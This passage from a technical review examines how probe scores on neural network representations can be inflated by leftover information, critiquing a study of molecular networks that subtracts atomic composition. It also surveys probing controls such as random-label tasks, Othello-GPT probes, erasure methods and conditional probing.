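| Property | Ceiling | Neural network, ANI-2x | Ridge, pretrained MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizability | 0.13 | 0.918 | 0.820 |
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 0.30 | 0.983 | 0.945 |
| HOMO-LUMO gap | 0.61 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| Dipole moment | 0.80 | 0.496 | 0.500 |

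Three of the four neural-network scores are above the ceiling, and the polarizability score is about seven times the ceiling. The network cannot have achieved these three scores from information independent of composition alone.

Steier compared the two columns of scores and suggested that ANI-2x retains much of the same information as MACE, but in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. The original version warns that composition might have contributed to the scores for polarizability and zero-point energy. The score for the HOMO-LUMO gap is also too high, although the original version treats the gap as the cleanest case. Even with the original version's smaller estimate of composition's share of the gap's variance, 28% instead of 39%, the ceiling would be only 0.72. Several of the neural-network scores in the revised version are too high as well.

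We can also estimate how much composition the network must have recovered for polarizability. The root-mean-square error was 0.29 standard deviations for the network (the square root of 0.082) and 0.36 for the composition regression, so the root-mean-square difference between their predictions is at most about 0.65. The composition predictions have a standard deviation of 0.93 in the same units, so the network must have captured at least half of their variance.

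We can't tell what caused a score above the ceiling from the score alone. Composition may have remained in ANI-2x's residual, or the subtraction may have added it. The network may also have received activations that still contained composition, as happened with the ridge scores for MACE.

Comparing the ridge score for polarizability with its ceiling would have exposed the error that Steier corrected in the revised version. Composition leaves only 0.13 of the variance in polarizability unexplained, so a linear probe on a correctly residualized representation could not score 0.820. The same check would not have revealed the error for the dipole moment, whose ridge score is below its ceiling.

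A score below the ceiling does not show where the information came from. A probe that recovered only the linear effect of composition on the HOMO-LUMO gap would score 0.39, all of it inflated, which is well below the ceiling of 0.61. The same would happen with any target for which composition explains less than half the variance. The check is most sensitive for targets like polarizability, where composition explains most of the variance.

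### Audits that pass while a signal remains

He and colleagues use a similar ceiling to test whether chest X-ray representations reveal who has a chest tube. Some of that information is unavoidable if the representations are to be useful for diagnosis, because patients with pneumothorax are much more likely to have a tube. The ceiling is the best AUC that anyone could achieve by guessing from the diagnosis alone:

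ceiling = 1/2 + |β|/2

Here β is the share of images with a tube that show pneumothorax (about 88%) minus the share of images without a tube that show it (about 11%), which gives a ceiling of 0.886. No probe can have a higher expected AUC if the representations contain no information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis provides.

The probes reached an AUC of 0.934 on the original RAD-DINO representations, so they must have used something other than the diagnosis. After LEACE, the AUC fell to 0.804. Comparing this with the ceiling would show no sign of a problem, but the probes still detected tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Their AUC there was 0.771, above the threshold of 0.578 that He and colleagues set by estimating how high such a score could get through noise alone.

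Overall AUC can hide this because it compares every image with a tube to every image without one, and about 80% of those pairs have different diagnoses. LEACE lowered the overall score by making these pairs harder to rank, but it had less effect on pairs with the same diagnosis, where the private information matters.

The overall score can also make one erasure method look worse than another when both remove the signal about equally well. He and colleagues designed a version of LEACE that removes the linear difference between patients with and without tubes separately within each diagnosis. Its overall AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.804 for ordinary LEACE, but within diagnoses the two scored almost the same, at 0.767 and 0.771. The new method's overall AUC was higher because it preserved more information about the diagnosis.

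They also criticize another common audit, training a linear probe on the erased representations and checking that it performs at chance. A fully trained logistic probe must have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, so this result is no evidence of privacy. The same kind of guarantee makes ridge score about zero on average atomic mass.

Their tests on CelebA, which used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, show how misleading this audit can be. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data in every test. On new images, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, while neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903.

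### Comparing molecules with the same formula

Another way to rule out composition as an explanation is to compare only molecules that share it. Isomers have identical composition features, so the subtraction removes the same amount from a given activation in both molecules. With the same fitted coefficients,

r₁ − r₂ = x₁ − x₂

Two isomers have the same composition, so the subtraction can neither create nor hide a difference between them. A flexible probe might still recover that composition, but this would not help it predict which isomer has the larger HOMO-LUMO gap.

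Steier trained a logistic classifier to make this choice for 38,784 pairs of isomers, drawn from 150 formulas. Its accuracy on the residuals ranged from 66.5% to 94.6%, depending on the network. Its accuracy was 52.5% on the composition part of the representation alone, which is the part that the subtraction removes.

That baseline is close to 50% by design. The composition part is identical for both isomers, so the classifier cannot distinguish them and can do little more than give the more common answer. Accuracy of 52.5% instead of 50% probably means the first molecule listed had the larger gap slightly more or less often than the second. The baseline does not show that the subtraction worked, because the two inputs would be identical however much composition remained in the residual.

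The accuracies from the residuals are better evidence of structural information, but they could be too high if the same molecules appeared in both training and test pairs. Steier reports using five-fold cross-validation but doesn't say whether training and test pairs shared molecules. The average molecule appears in about 40 pairs, so if the pairs were assigned to folds at random, nearly every molecule in a test pair would also have appeared in training.

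The classifier could then learn where particular molecules rank. Suppose it learns from training pairs that molecule A has a larger gap than B, and B a larger gap than C. It could order A and C correctly in a test pair without having learned anything that applies to new molecules.

Wide representations would make this easier. For a formula with n molecules, all the differences between pairs can be calculated from n − 1 of them, so the 38,784 pairs contain at most 1,781 independent differences. A linear classifier for ANI-2x has 1,008 weights, more than half that number, while one for SchNet has 128. Random folds could therefore inflate ANI-2x's accuracy more than SchNet's. Keeping all the isomers of a formula in the same fold would prevent this.

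A second analysis avoids this problem because it involves no training. Steier measured the distance between the residuals of each pair of isomers and compared it with the difference in their HOMO-LUMO gaps. The rank correlation was positive for all seven networks in this comparison, ranging from 0.077 for SchNet to 0.768 for PaiNN. The representations therefore contain some structural information related to the gap, though the relationship is weak in several networks.

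The same correlations for the composition part were all within 0.005 of zero. Steier takes this as confirmation that the method separates composition from geometry, but two isomers have identical composition parts, so the distance between those parts should be zero for every pair. Any variation is probably rounding error.

Comparing isomers cannot measure how much composition inflates a probe's R² across the whole dataset, where most pairs of molecules have different formulas. The result also depends heavily on the most common formulas, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. A formula with 100 molecules in the sample contributes 4,950 pairs, while one with ten contributes 45.

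### Random subspaces

Removing almost anything from a representation could lower a probe's score. For pretrained MACE, the ridge score for the HOMO-LUMO gap fell from 0.786 to 0.364 when Steier subtracted composition. To attribute the drop to composition, a researcher has to show that removing something else of the same size would have lowered the score less.

Steier's revised version includes a random-subspace control for that comparison. In this kind of test, the researcher removes a random subspace with as many dimensions as the composition features span, retrains the probe, and repeats the process with several other random subspaces. Removing six random directions out of 256 should have little effect on the score, because many activations carry overlapping information. If removing composition has a much larger effect, composition, or something correlated with it, accounted for much of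 the original score.

But this control cannot show that the removal was complete. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied a common experiment in which researchers delete the direction that a probe uses from a model's activations and measure how much worse the model performs its task. If performance hardly changes, they conclude that the model did not need the information. Jiang found that a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy in every case, even when he deleted every direction that the first probe used, because the same information was available elsewhere in the representation.

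Jiang then removed the information more thoroughly with INLP and compared the effect with that of removing random subspaces of the same size. Representations that had earlier seemed irrelevant to the model's performance turned out to carry most of the information needed for the task.

Retraining the probe shows whether the information is still there, and comparing against random subspaces shows whether the damage is specific to what was removed. But INLP is linear, like residualization, so it can also leave nonlinear traces of the information behind.

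### Random labels and memorization

A flexible probe can also score well by memorizing its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag every time the word appeared.

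A language model has no reason to encode these random tags, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
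| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points better at memorizing random tags, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing it to ten hidden units made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

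This test addresses a different problem from the one in the mass experiment. Hewitt and Liang removed nothing from the representation, so the probe could identify the word, and they were concerned with how it used that information. In the mass experiment, the problem is that the probe can still identify composition after the researcher has tried to remove it.

A probe could pass one test and fail the other. A small set of trees might be unable to learn random labels but still recover average atomic mass, because it changes smoothly with composition and the trees do not need to memorize a separate value for each formula. Conversely, a probe that could memorize an enormous amount could not recover composition from a residual that was truly independent of it.

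Selectivity is also hard to attribute to the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the random tags fell substantially for all three probing methods when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a randomly initialized one. Memorizing a word's tag is easier when the representation makes the word easy to recognize. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best probe memorizes the vocabulary and guesses the most common tag for any new word.

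Random labels can still complement a check on known nuisance variables. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that the researchers can build from superficial differences between the two sets of questions. For molecules, the equivalent of that classifier would be a flexible predictor trained on composition alone, which would also give a stricter ceiling.

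Researchers could also adapt the random labels to test a residual directly. They would assign each formula a random number, split its isomers between the training and test sets, and train the probe to predict the number. If the residual were independent of composition, the probe should score about zero however much it could memorize, because the residual would contain no information about a test molecule's formula. A clearly positive score would show that the residual still contained some of that information. A score of zero would be weaker evidence of independence, since the probe might detect broad differences in composition but be unable to learn 150 unrelated numbers.

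## Where linear probes are faithful and where they mislead

Steier recommends linear probes on residuals because flexible ones can recover the removed composition. This is clearly good advice for average atomic mass, because the linear score has to be about zero. A linear probe is also the right tool for measuring what a linear predictor could get from a residual. It is much less reliable as a measure of how much structural information a representation contains, because composition can still raise the score and the probe can miss structure that a more flexible one would find.

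### What a linear predictor can use

Researchers often reuse a trained network by freezing it and fitting a weighted sum of its activations to a small set of new labels. Steier argues that a high linear probe score is a large advantage for this kind of reuse, but a smaller one if the activations feed into another deep network.

A probe's score also depends on how much training data it gets. In the original version of the study, Steier trained ridge probes to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap from unsubtracted activations. MACE had the highest score with 100 training molecules, but with 1,500 it scored 0.786, below ANI-2x at 0.804.

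Linear scores can also show what training does to a representation. Steier trained one copy of PaiNN on the gap and another on energy, and the gap-trained copy scored 0.223 higher on the residual. For MACE, the difference was 0.338. In ViSNet, which was also trained on the gap, the score rose from 0.361 after the first layer to 0.467 after the sixth and 0.504 in the output network. Training on a property seems to make it easier to read with a weighted sum, as expected if the network's own last step is a weighted sum. The PaiNN comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the energy-trained copy predicted energy poorly, with a typical error of about 30 electronvolts.

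These differences may not be entirely structural. Training on the gap would also tend to make a network represent how the gap depends on composition, including any part of that dependence that a linear regression misses.

### How composition can raise a linear score

In the earlier z³ example, subtracting the best-fit line left residuals of 4.2, −3.6, −5.4 and 4.8 for z = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A linear probe cannot predict z from them. But suppose the target is (z − 1.5)², which z also determines completely. The best linear probe predicts 1.25 + 0.217r:

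| z | Residual r | Target (z − 1.5)² | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 2.25 | 2.16 |
| 1 | −3.6 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −5.4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 2.25 | 2.29 |

The probe's R² is 0.978, and all of it comes from the removed variable. Subtracting the linear part of z³ left a U-shaped curve that happens to resemble the target.

The same residuals gave a linear score of only 0.080 on z², which differs from the other target, (z − 1.5)², only by 3z − 2.25. The probe can predict (z − 1.5)² but not 3z, which accounts for most of the variance of z². A linear score is therefore most inflated when the target depends on composition almost entirely through nonlinear terms such as squares and products.

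The two simplest checks would both miss this. A linear probe would pass a control based on z itself, and the ceiling from a linear regression would be 1, because a straight line in z explains none of the variance of (z − 1.5)². A flexible predictor trained on z would explain all of that variance and lower the ceiling to 0, which would expose the problem.

The HOMO-LUMO gap could easily have this kind of dependence. A molecule's formula fixes the total number of its rings and extra bonds, counting a double bond as one and a triple bond as two. For the elements in QM9, with the usual number of bonds per atom, this total is

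(2C + 2 + N − H − F) / 2

where the letters stand for the numbers of atoms. Double bonds often lower the gap, so the total should help predict it. But like total mass, it involves the atom count multiplied by element fractions, which Steier's subtraction does not remove.

Steier acknowledges in the revised version that nonlinear functions of composition "will remain in the residual and be attributed to 'geometry.'" This applies to ridge as well as to trees. The original version called the ridge score a lower bound on a representation's geometric content, because the subtraction can remove geometric information correlated with composition. That loss lowers the score, but leftover composition raises it, so the score is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

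Composition may explain more of the gap than the 39% that a linear regression captures, and any excess could inflate the ridge scores. If a flexible predictor given only composition could explain 49%, leftover composition could contribute up to 0.10 to a ridge score. That would account for all of MACE QM9's 0.100 but less than a fifth of PaiNN's 0.534. The comparisons between isomers also show that the residuals contain some structural information, so inflation is unlikely to fully explain the high ridge scores.

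### Neural networks on the same residuals

In the revised version, Steier also trained neural networks with two hidden layers to predict the gap from the residuals:

| Network | Ridge R² | Neural-network R² | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | 0.534 | 0.833 | 0.30 |
| ViSNet | 0.468 | 0.789 | 0.32 |
| MACE pretrained | 0.363 | 0.753 | 0.39 |
| ANI-2x | 0.327 | 0.607 | 0.28 |
| SchNet | 0.260 | 0.470 | 0.21 |
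| DimeNet++ | 0.241 | 0.345 | 0.10 |
| MACE QM9 | 0.100 | 0.439 | 0.34 |

Steier attributes the increases to geometric information in the residual that a linear probe cannot recover. This cannot fully explain the increases for the top three networks, because their neural-network scores exceed the ceiling of 0.611.

The probe on PaiNN must have recovered at least roughly a third of composition's linear effect. Composition linearly explains 0.389 of the variance, so a probe that captured a fraction s of that effect would leave at least (1 − s)² × 0.389 of the variance unexplained. The probe left only 0.167 unexplained, so s must be at least 0.34.

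Scores below the ceiling are ambiguous. Steier concludes from MACE QM9's increase of 0.339 that the model contains rich geometric structure in a nonlinear form. Recovered composition could also explain the increase, because the linear effect of composition alone is 0.389. Trees had recovered average atomic mass from MACE QM9's residuals with an R² of 0.71, so a flexible probe could find at least some composition there. Steier says the neural network moves MACE QM9 from last place to fourth, but the scores in the table put it sixth of seven.

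Composition could also account for nearly all of the increase on every other network. The largest increase, 0.390 for pretrained MACE, almost exactly equals the linear effect of composition. The neural networks may still have captured nonlinear structure, and shuffling the residuals among isomers would help show how much.

The evidence that ANI-2x is unusually nonlinear has also weakened. The original version reported a ridge score of −0.792 and a neural-network score of 0.784, and Steier concluded that composition and geometry were severely entangled. Ridge can normally fall back on a constant guess, so a score that far below zero suggests a faulty procedure more than hidden information. The revised ridge score is 0.331, but in the revised discussion Steier still compares it with the old 0.784 and calls the difference the largest of any network. In the newer comparison, made after Steier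 compressed ANI-2x's activations to 128 numbers, its increase from the ridge score to the neural-network score is the third smallest.

### Othello-GPT

A nonlinear probe is easier to interpret when nothing has been subtracted from the representation. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, the small language model in *Emergent World Representations*. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the board. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white.

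Linear probes trained to predict the board state from Othello-GPT's activations had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. The nonlinear probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of the model with random weights. There, the nonlinear probe's error rate was at least 25.4%. Its success on the trained model therefore depended on something the model had learned, and the researchers concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly.

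Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a different description of the same board made it linear. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
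| Neural network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

If we know whose turn it is, describing a disc by its colour gives the same information as describing it by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let s be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if m × s is 1 and white if it is −1. A linear probe can read m and s separately but cannot multiply them. Most of its 75% accuracy on colour probably comes from telling empty squares from occupied ones, which does not require knowing whose turn it is.

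Nanda and colleagues also edited the activations to test whether the model used these directions. They flipped a disc by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours", then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated edit based on a nonlinear probe and 2.72 with no edit.

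The linear probe failed at first because of how the researchers had defined the target. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. In their example, an activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The activation is a nonlinear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Similarly, a network might represent the reciprocal of the HOMO-LUMO gap linearly, and a ridge probe could then score lower on the gap than on its reciprocal.

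Even a nearly perfect linear probe can miss part of how a model organizes information. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) revisits Othello-GPT, where an ordinary linear probe learns a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and state. A probe that builds those directions from shared descriptions of squares and states also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of the ordinary probe's 98,304. The directions are evidently related, which the ordinary probe's accuracy does not reveal.

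### How flexible a probe should be

Hewitt and Liang argued for simple probes mainly because large neural network probes could memorize random tags almost as well as they learned real ones. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the neural network probe also often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe was much less likely to make. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural network detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself, which would make it a less faithful guide to ELMo's representation.

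Memorization can also distort comparisons between layers. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity was lower for the first layer (26.0) than for the second (31.4). The first layer may have higher accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to recognize.

Hewitt and Liang concluded that a simple probe could not recover some information about sentence structure. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe based on products of pairs of activations scored 89.0%, while two neural networks scored 92.3% and 93.9%. After the researchers tuned all the probes for selectivity, the network with two hidden layers still scored higher than the simpler probe, at 92.8% compared with 91.0%, but the network with one hidden layer scored slightly lower, at 90.5%. *A Survey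 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar evidence from several languages, in which a kernel-based probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes.

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R. Any probe gives a lower bound:

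I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average cross-entropy loss)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the representation. A probe with a lower loss gives a higher bound, which is closer to the truth. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the information, and the neural network's mistakes on company names are a reason to look for a more accurate probe.

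Their own experiments show that strong probes can miss information too. A word can in principle be worked out from its BERT vector, so the vector should contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the word's identity does. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. In six of eleven languages, they still extracted less information from BERT than from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector.

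Pimentel and colleagues also show that the total amount of information in a representation may not be very interesting. If BERT gives every sentence a distinct representation, that representation contains exactly as much information as the sentence itself. Similarly, the elements and positions of a molecule's atoms determine its HOMO-LUMO gap, so even an untrained network's representation would contain everything needed to compute the gap if the network preserved its input. They therefore recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information, though they say this is hard to define. A linear probe's score is a crude measure of how easy the extraction is.

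The argument for using the strongest probe is even weaker for residuals. It concerns a representation computed only from the network's input, but a residual also depends on the composition features that the researcher subtracts. A stronger probe better estimates everything in the residual, including composition information that the subtraction left behind or added, but the researcher wants to know what the representation contains beyond composition.

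### Principled nonlinear probes

Lee and Kondor offer a less arbitrary way to choose nonlinear probes. They show that, under certain conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to give the same predictions from either one. They prove that if a family meets this requirement and is a linear space with a fixed number of adjustable coefficients, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case.

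Boosted trees don't meet this standard, because each split uses a single activation. If we mixed the activations together without losing information, the trees could no longer make the same splits.

Degree-two probes add squares and products of activations to a linear probe's inputs. With 128 activations, a full degree-two probe has 8,385 coefficients, far more than the 1,600 training molecules in each of Steier's folds. Lee and Kondor use fewer coefficients by multiplying only a few weighted sums of activations. On a task about agreement between words, this raised AUC by 0.168 to 0.200 over linear probes in models of several sizes. A degree-two probe could also compute m × s, the product that the linear probe on Othello-GPT lacked.

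But a principled family of probes can still recover a removed signal. On the z³ residuals above, a linear probe scores 0 when predicting z, a degree-two probe 0.37 and a degree-three probe 1. Lee and Kondor's criterion ensures that a probe does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but it does not show whether the subtraction worked.

### Linear success without learning

Linear probes work well on deep nonlinear networks. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that the directions they find can often steer a model's behaviour too, and attributes the success of linear methods to the networks' architecture. However, a high linear probe score does not always show that a network has learned much about the target.

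In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) converted two hidden numbers into 256 random waves and passed the waves through a small neural network. With about 100 or more activations, a linear probe could recover the hidden numbers almost perfectly even if the network was untrained, because a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function.

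A linear probe can be paired with a reverse test that predicts the activations from the hidden numbers. With 1,024 activations, the hidden numbers linearly explained 99% of the variance in a trained network's activations, but about 20% in an untrained network's. The ordinary linear probe scored about 1 on both networks. A low score on the reverse test does not rule out that the information is present, because the information may take up a small part of the representation or be encoded nonlinearly.

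Real molecular properties are harder to predict than two hidden numbers, so we should not expect a random network to score near 1 on the HOMO-LUMO gap. But untrained baselines can be strong on real tasks. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from the output of an untrained network applied to ELMo's basic word vectors, 0.9 points below its accuracy on ELMo's trained first layer. Applying the same subtraction and ridge probe to an untrained copy of each molecular network would show how much of the trained network's score came from training.

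### Changed conditions

A linear probe can also work perfectly on one dataset and fail on another. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has activations by letting the concepts' directions overlap.

Suppose two activations represent three concepts. Concept A adds (1, 0) to the activations, B adds (0, 1) and C adds (−2, −1). The training data contain only inputs with A and B, which give (1, 1), and inputs with B and C, which give (−2, 0). A linear probe can detect A perfectly on these data by checking whether the first activation is positive. But an input with A and C gives (−1, −1), which the probe misclassifies as lacking A. Another linear probe would have worked for all three combinations, but it fits the training data no better than the first.

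When there are many concepts, there may be no linear probe that works. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, a nonlinear method needs about 920 activations to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. These figures assume that the concepts combine linearly and that only a few are active at once. In their tests on a small language model, Pythia-70M, only one of the unsupervised methods did better than probing the raw activations, so the practical advantage of nonlinear recovery is less clear than the theoretical one.

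Linear probes can also recover a residualized signal when the residualization is applied to new data. Suppose a researcher fits a line to z³ for values of z from 0 to 3, then uses it to residualize items with z from 2 to 5. The residuals are −5.4, 4.8, 33 and 85.2, which rise with z, and a new linear probe trained on them recovers z with an R² of 0.91. The same could happen if someone fitted a composition subtraction on small molecules and applied it to larger ones.

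### Combining simple and flexible probes

Many researchers use linear probes for their main results and check them with nonlinear ones. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), a linear probe's errors grew on more intense cases. The errors of a two-layer neural network and a small transformer also grew on these cases, so the linear probe's simplicity was probably not the cause.

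*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a more systematic check. The researchers train neural-network probes of increasing size on both true and shuffled labels. If a larger probe improves much more on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, the representation probably contains information that smaller probes could not extract.

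This check needs a different control when the probe is trained on residuals. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to both composition and structure, so a probe that relied entirely on leftover composition would still pass. Average atomic mass and total mass would be better controls. A researcher could increase the size of the probe until it began to predict these masses, and treat any further improvement in predicting the HOMO-LUMO gap as suspect.

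## Other ways to measure what a representation adds

When a flexible probe scores well on a residual, some of that score may come from composition. A researcher can remove composition more thoroughly, but this mainly helps linear probes. Another option is to leave the representation unchanged and give the probe the composition features as extra inputs, which works for both linear and flexible probes.

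### Removing squares and products

Steier's subtraction removes only what a weighted sum of the six composition features can predict. Adding the six squares and fifteen pairwise products of those features gives 27 features in total. The proof that a linear probe scores zero then covers every quadratic function of the original six. These functions include total mass and the total number of rings and extra bonds, which could no longer inflate a ridge score.

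Only 21 of the 27 features are linearly independent, because the element fractions sum to one. For example, multiplying the carbon fraction by each of the six fractions, including itself, and adding the results gives back the carbon fraction. A researcher can therefore drop the six original fractions and keep the 21 squares and products, because weighted sums of these can reproduce all 27 features.

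Flexible probes can still find higher-order traces of z. In the earlier example where x = z³, subtracting the best quadratic fit leaves residuals of −0.3, 0.9, −0.9 and 0.3 for z = 0, 1, 2 and 3. These are much smaller than after the linear fit, but all four differ, so a tree can still recover z exactly. Subtracting a quadratic fit can also add information about z, just as subtracting a linear one did. In the 16-item data, where the activation was 0 or 1 and almost unrelated to z, the best coefficient for z² is zero, so the residual is unchanged and a tree still recovers z perfectly from it.

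Adding more functions to the regression eventually removes everything. Steier's 2,000 molecules have 219 different formulas, and a fifth-degree polynomial in the composition features has 252 independent terms. When Weon and Kang used a regression with far more features than examples, an unpenalized subtraction reduced a linear probe's AUC on the removed signal to between 0.48 and 0.49. But the adjusted score also lost most of its ability to predict the correct label, as its AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.534 on SNLI and from 0.967 to 0.664 on SICK.

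### Subtracting the average at each composition

A researcher can subtract the average activation at each value of z, which avoids having to choose which functions of z to remove. For molecules, this means subtracting the average over all isomers with the same formula. The residual then averages zero at every z, so it has zero covariance with every function of z. A linear probe therefore cannot achieve lower squared error than a constant guess on any numerical target that depends only on composition. This prevents inflated scores like the R² of 0.978 that a linear probe reached on (z − 1.5)² in the z³ example.

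Trees have no such guarantee. These are the residuals in the 16-item data after subtracting the average of x at each z:

| z | Average of x | Residual if x = 1 | Residual if x = 0 | (z − 1.5)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 2.25 |

The original activation x cannot predict (z − 1.5)² at all, because the target averages 1.25 both when x is 0 and when x is 1. After the subtraction, the target is 2.25 whenever the residual is 0.5 or −0.5, and 0.25 otherwise. A tree can therefore get an R² of 1 from the residual, compared with 0 from the original activation, even though the subtraction removed the average perfectly.

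Estimating the averages is also hard when there are many formulas. If only one training molecule has a given formula, the average equals that molecule's own activations, so the molecule's residual is zero. A flexible regression of each activation on composition can share information between similar formulas, but its errors leave some information about composition in the residuals.

The method is more practical when z has few values and each is common. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, compared two networks that predict energies and forces in materials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S. Both networks receive each atom's element as input, which could make their representations look alike. They subtracted each element's average vector from the vectors of about 30,000 atoms. At the start of the networks, a linear measure of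 similarity fell from 0.862 to 0.004, so nearly all the apparent similarity there came from the elements. In the last layers it fell only from 0.617 to 0.358.

### Matching whole distributions

An edit stops every probe only if the whole distribution of the edited representation, not just its average, is the same at every z. For automated text scores, Weon and Kang tested a simple way to do this called a conditional-quantile eraser. They combined the surface features into one number, sorted the examples by it into about 20 equal groups, and replaced each example's score with its rank within its group, breaking ties at random.

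In the 16-item data, the groups would be the four values of z. At z = 1, the three items with x = 0 would get random ranks between 0 and 0.75, and the one item with x = 1 would get a random rank between 0.75 and 1. At z = 2, the dividing line between the two ranges would be 0.25. Ranks would be spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every z, so no probe could use them to predict z or any function of it.

Weon and Kang estimated the groups and ranks on training data and applied them to held-out examples. They then trained a random forest to recover the surface signal:

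| Dataset | Forest AUC after linear subtraction | Forest AUC after eraser | AUC for correct label after linear subtraction | AUC for correct label after eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.827 | 0.506 | 0.880 | 0.886 |
| SICK | 0.895 | 0.503 | 0.906 | 0.822 |
| WikiQA | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.809 | 0.818 |
| ASNQ | 0.595 | 0.505 | 0.770 | 0.777 |
| TriviaQA | 0.539 | 0.504 | 0.636 | 0.649 |

The eraser reduced the forest's performance to about chance on all five datasets, including SNLI, where linear subtraction had made the signal easier to recover. It preserved agreement with the correct labels slightly better than linear subtraction on four datasets but much worse on SICK. The output is also only a rank, so it no longer shows how far apart two scores were. When Weon and Kang computed the ranks on the same examples they tested, the signal was recoverable again, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.65.

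The result is strong evidence against one kind of probe and one summary of the surface features. Other combinations of those features could still be recovered.

The method is hard to extend to whole representations because ranking each activation separately is not enough. Suppose two activations are each 1 or −1 equally often at every z, but they are always equal when z = 0 and always opposite when z = 1. Neither activation alone predicts z, but their product identifies it. An eraser would have to match the joint distribution of hundreds of activations across values of z, and Steier's sample has only about nine molecules per formula for estimating that distribution. The nonlinear erasers described earlier approximate this kind of matching.

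### Giving the probe composition

A researcher can measure what the activations add to composition without removing composition from them. This takes two models, one trained on z and the other on z and x together. The difference between their scores on new molecules is the gain from adding the representation.

Recovering composition from the activations would not help the second model, as long as the first has already learned everything about the target that composition can predict. Boosted trees and neural networks are therefore acceptable here. This method also subtracts nothing from the activations, so it can't add a hidden copy of z to them.

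Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed this approach for language models. They contrasted it with the usual comparison, in which a researcher subtracts the score of a baseline B from the score of the representation:

baselined gain = score(x) − score(B)

conditional gain = score(B and x) − score(B)

The baselined gain and the conditional gain can have opposite signs. Suppose composition explains 80% of a target's variance, and a representation contains only the structural information that explains the other 20%. The baselined gain is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, which makes the representation look useless. The conditional gain is 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20, the share of variance that the representation explains beyond composition.

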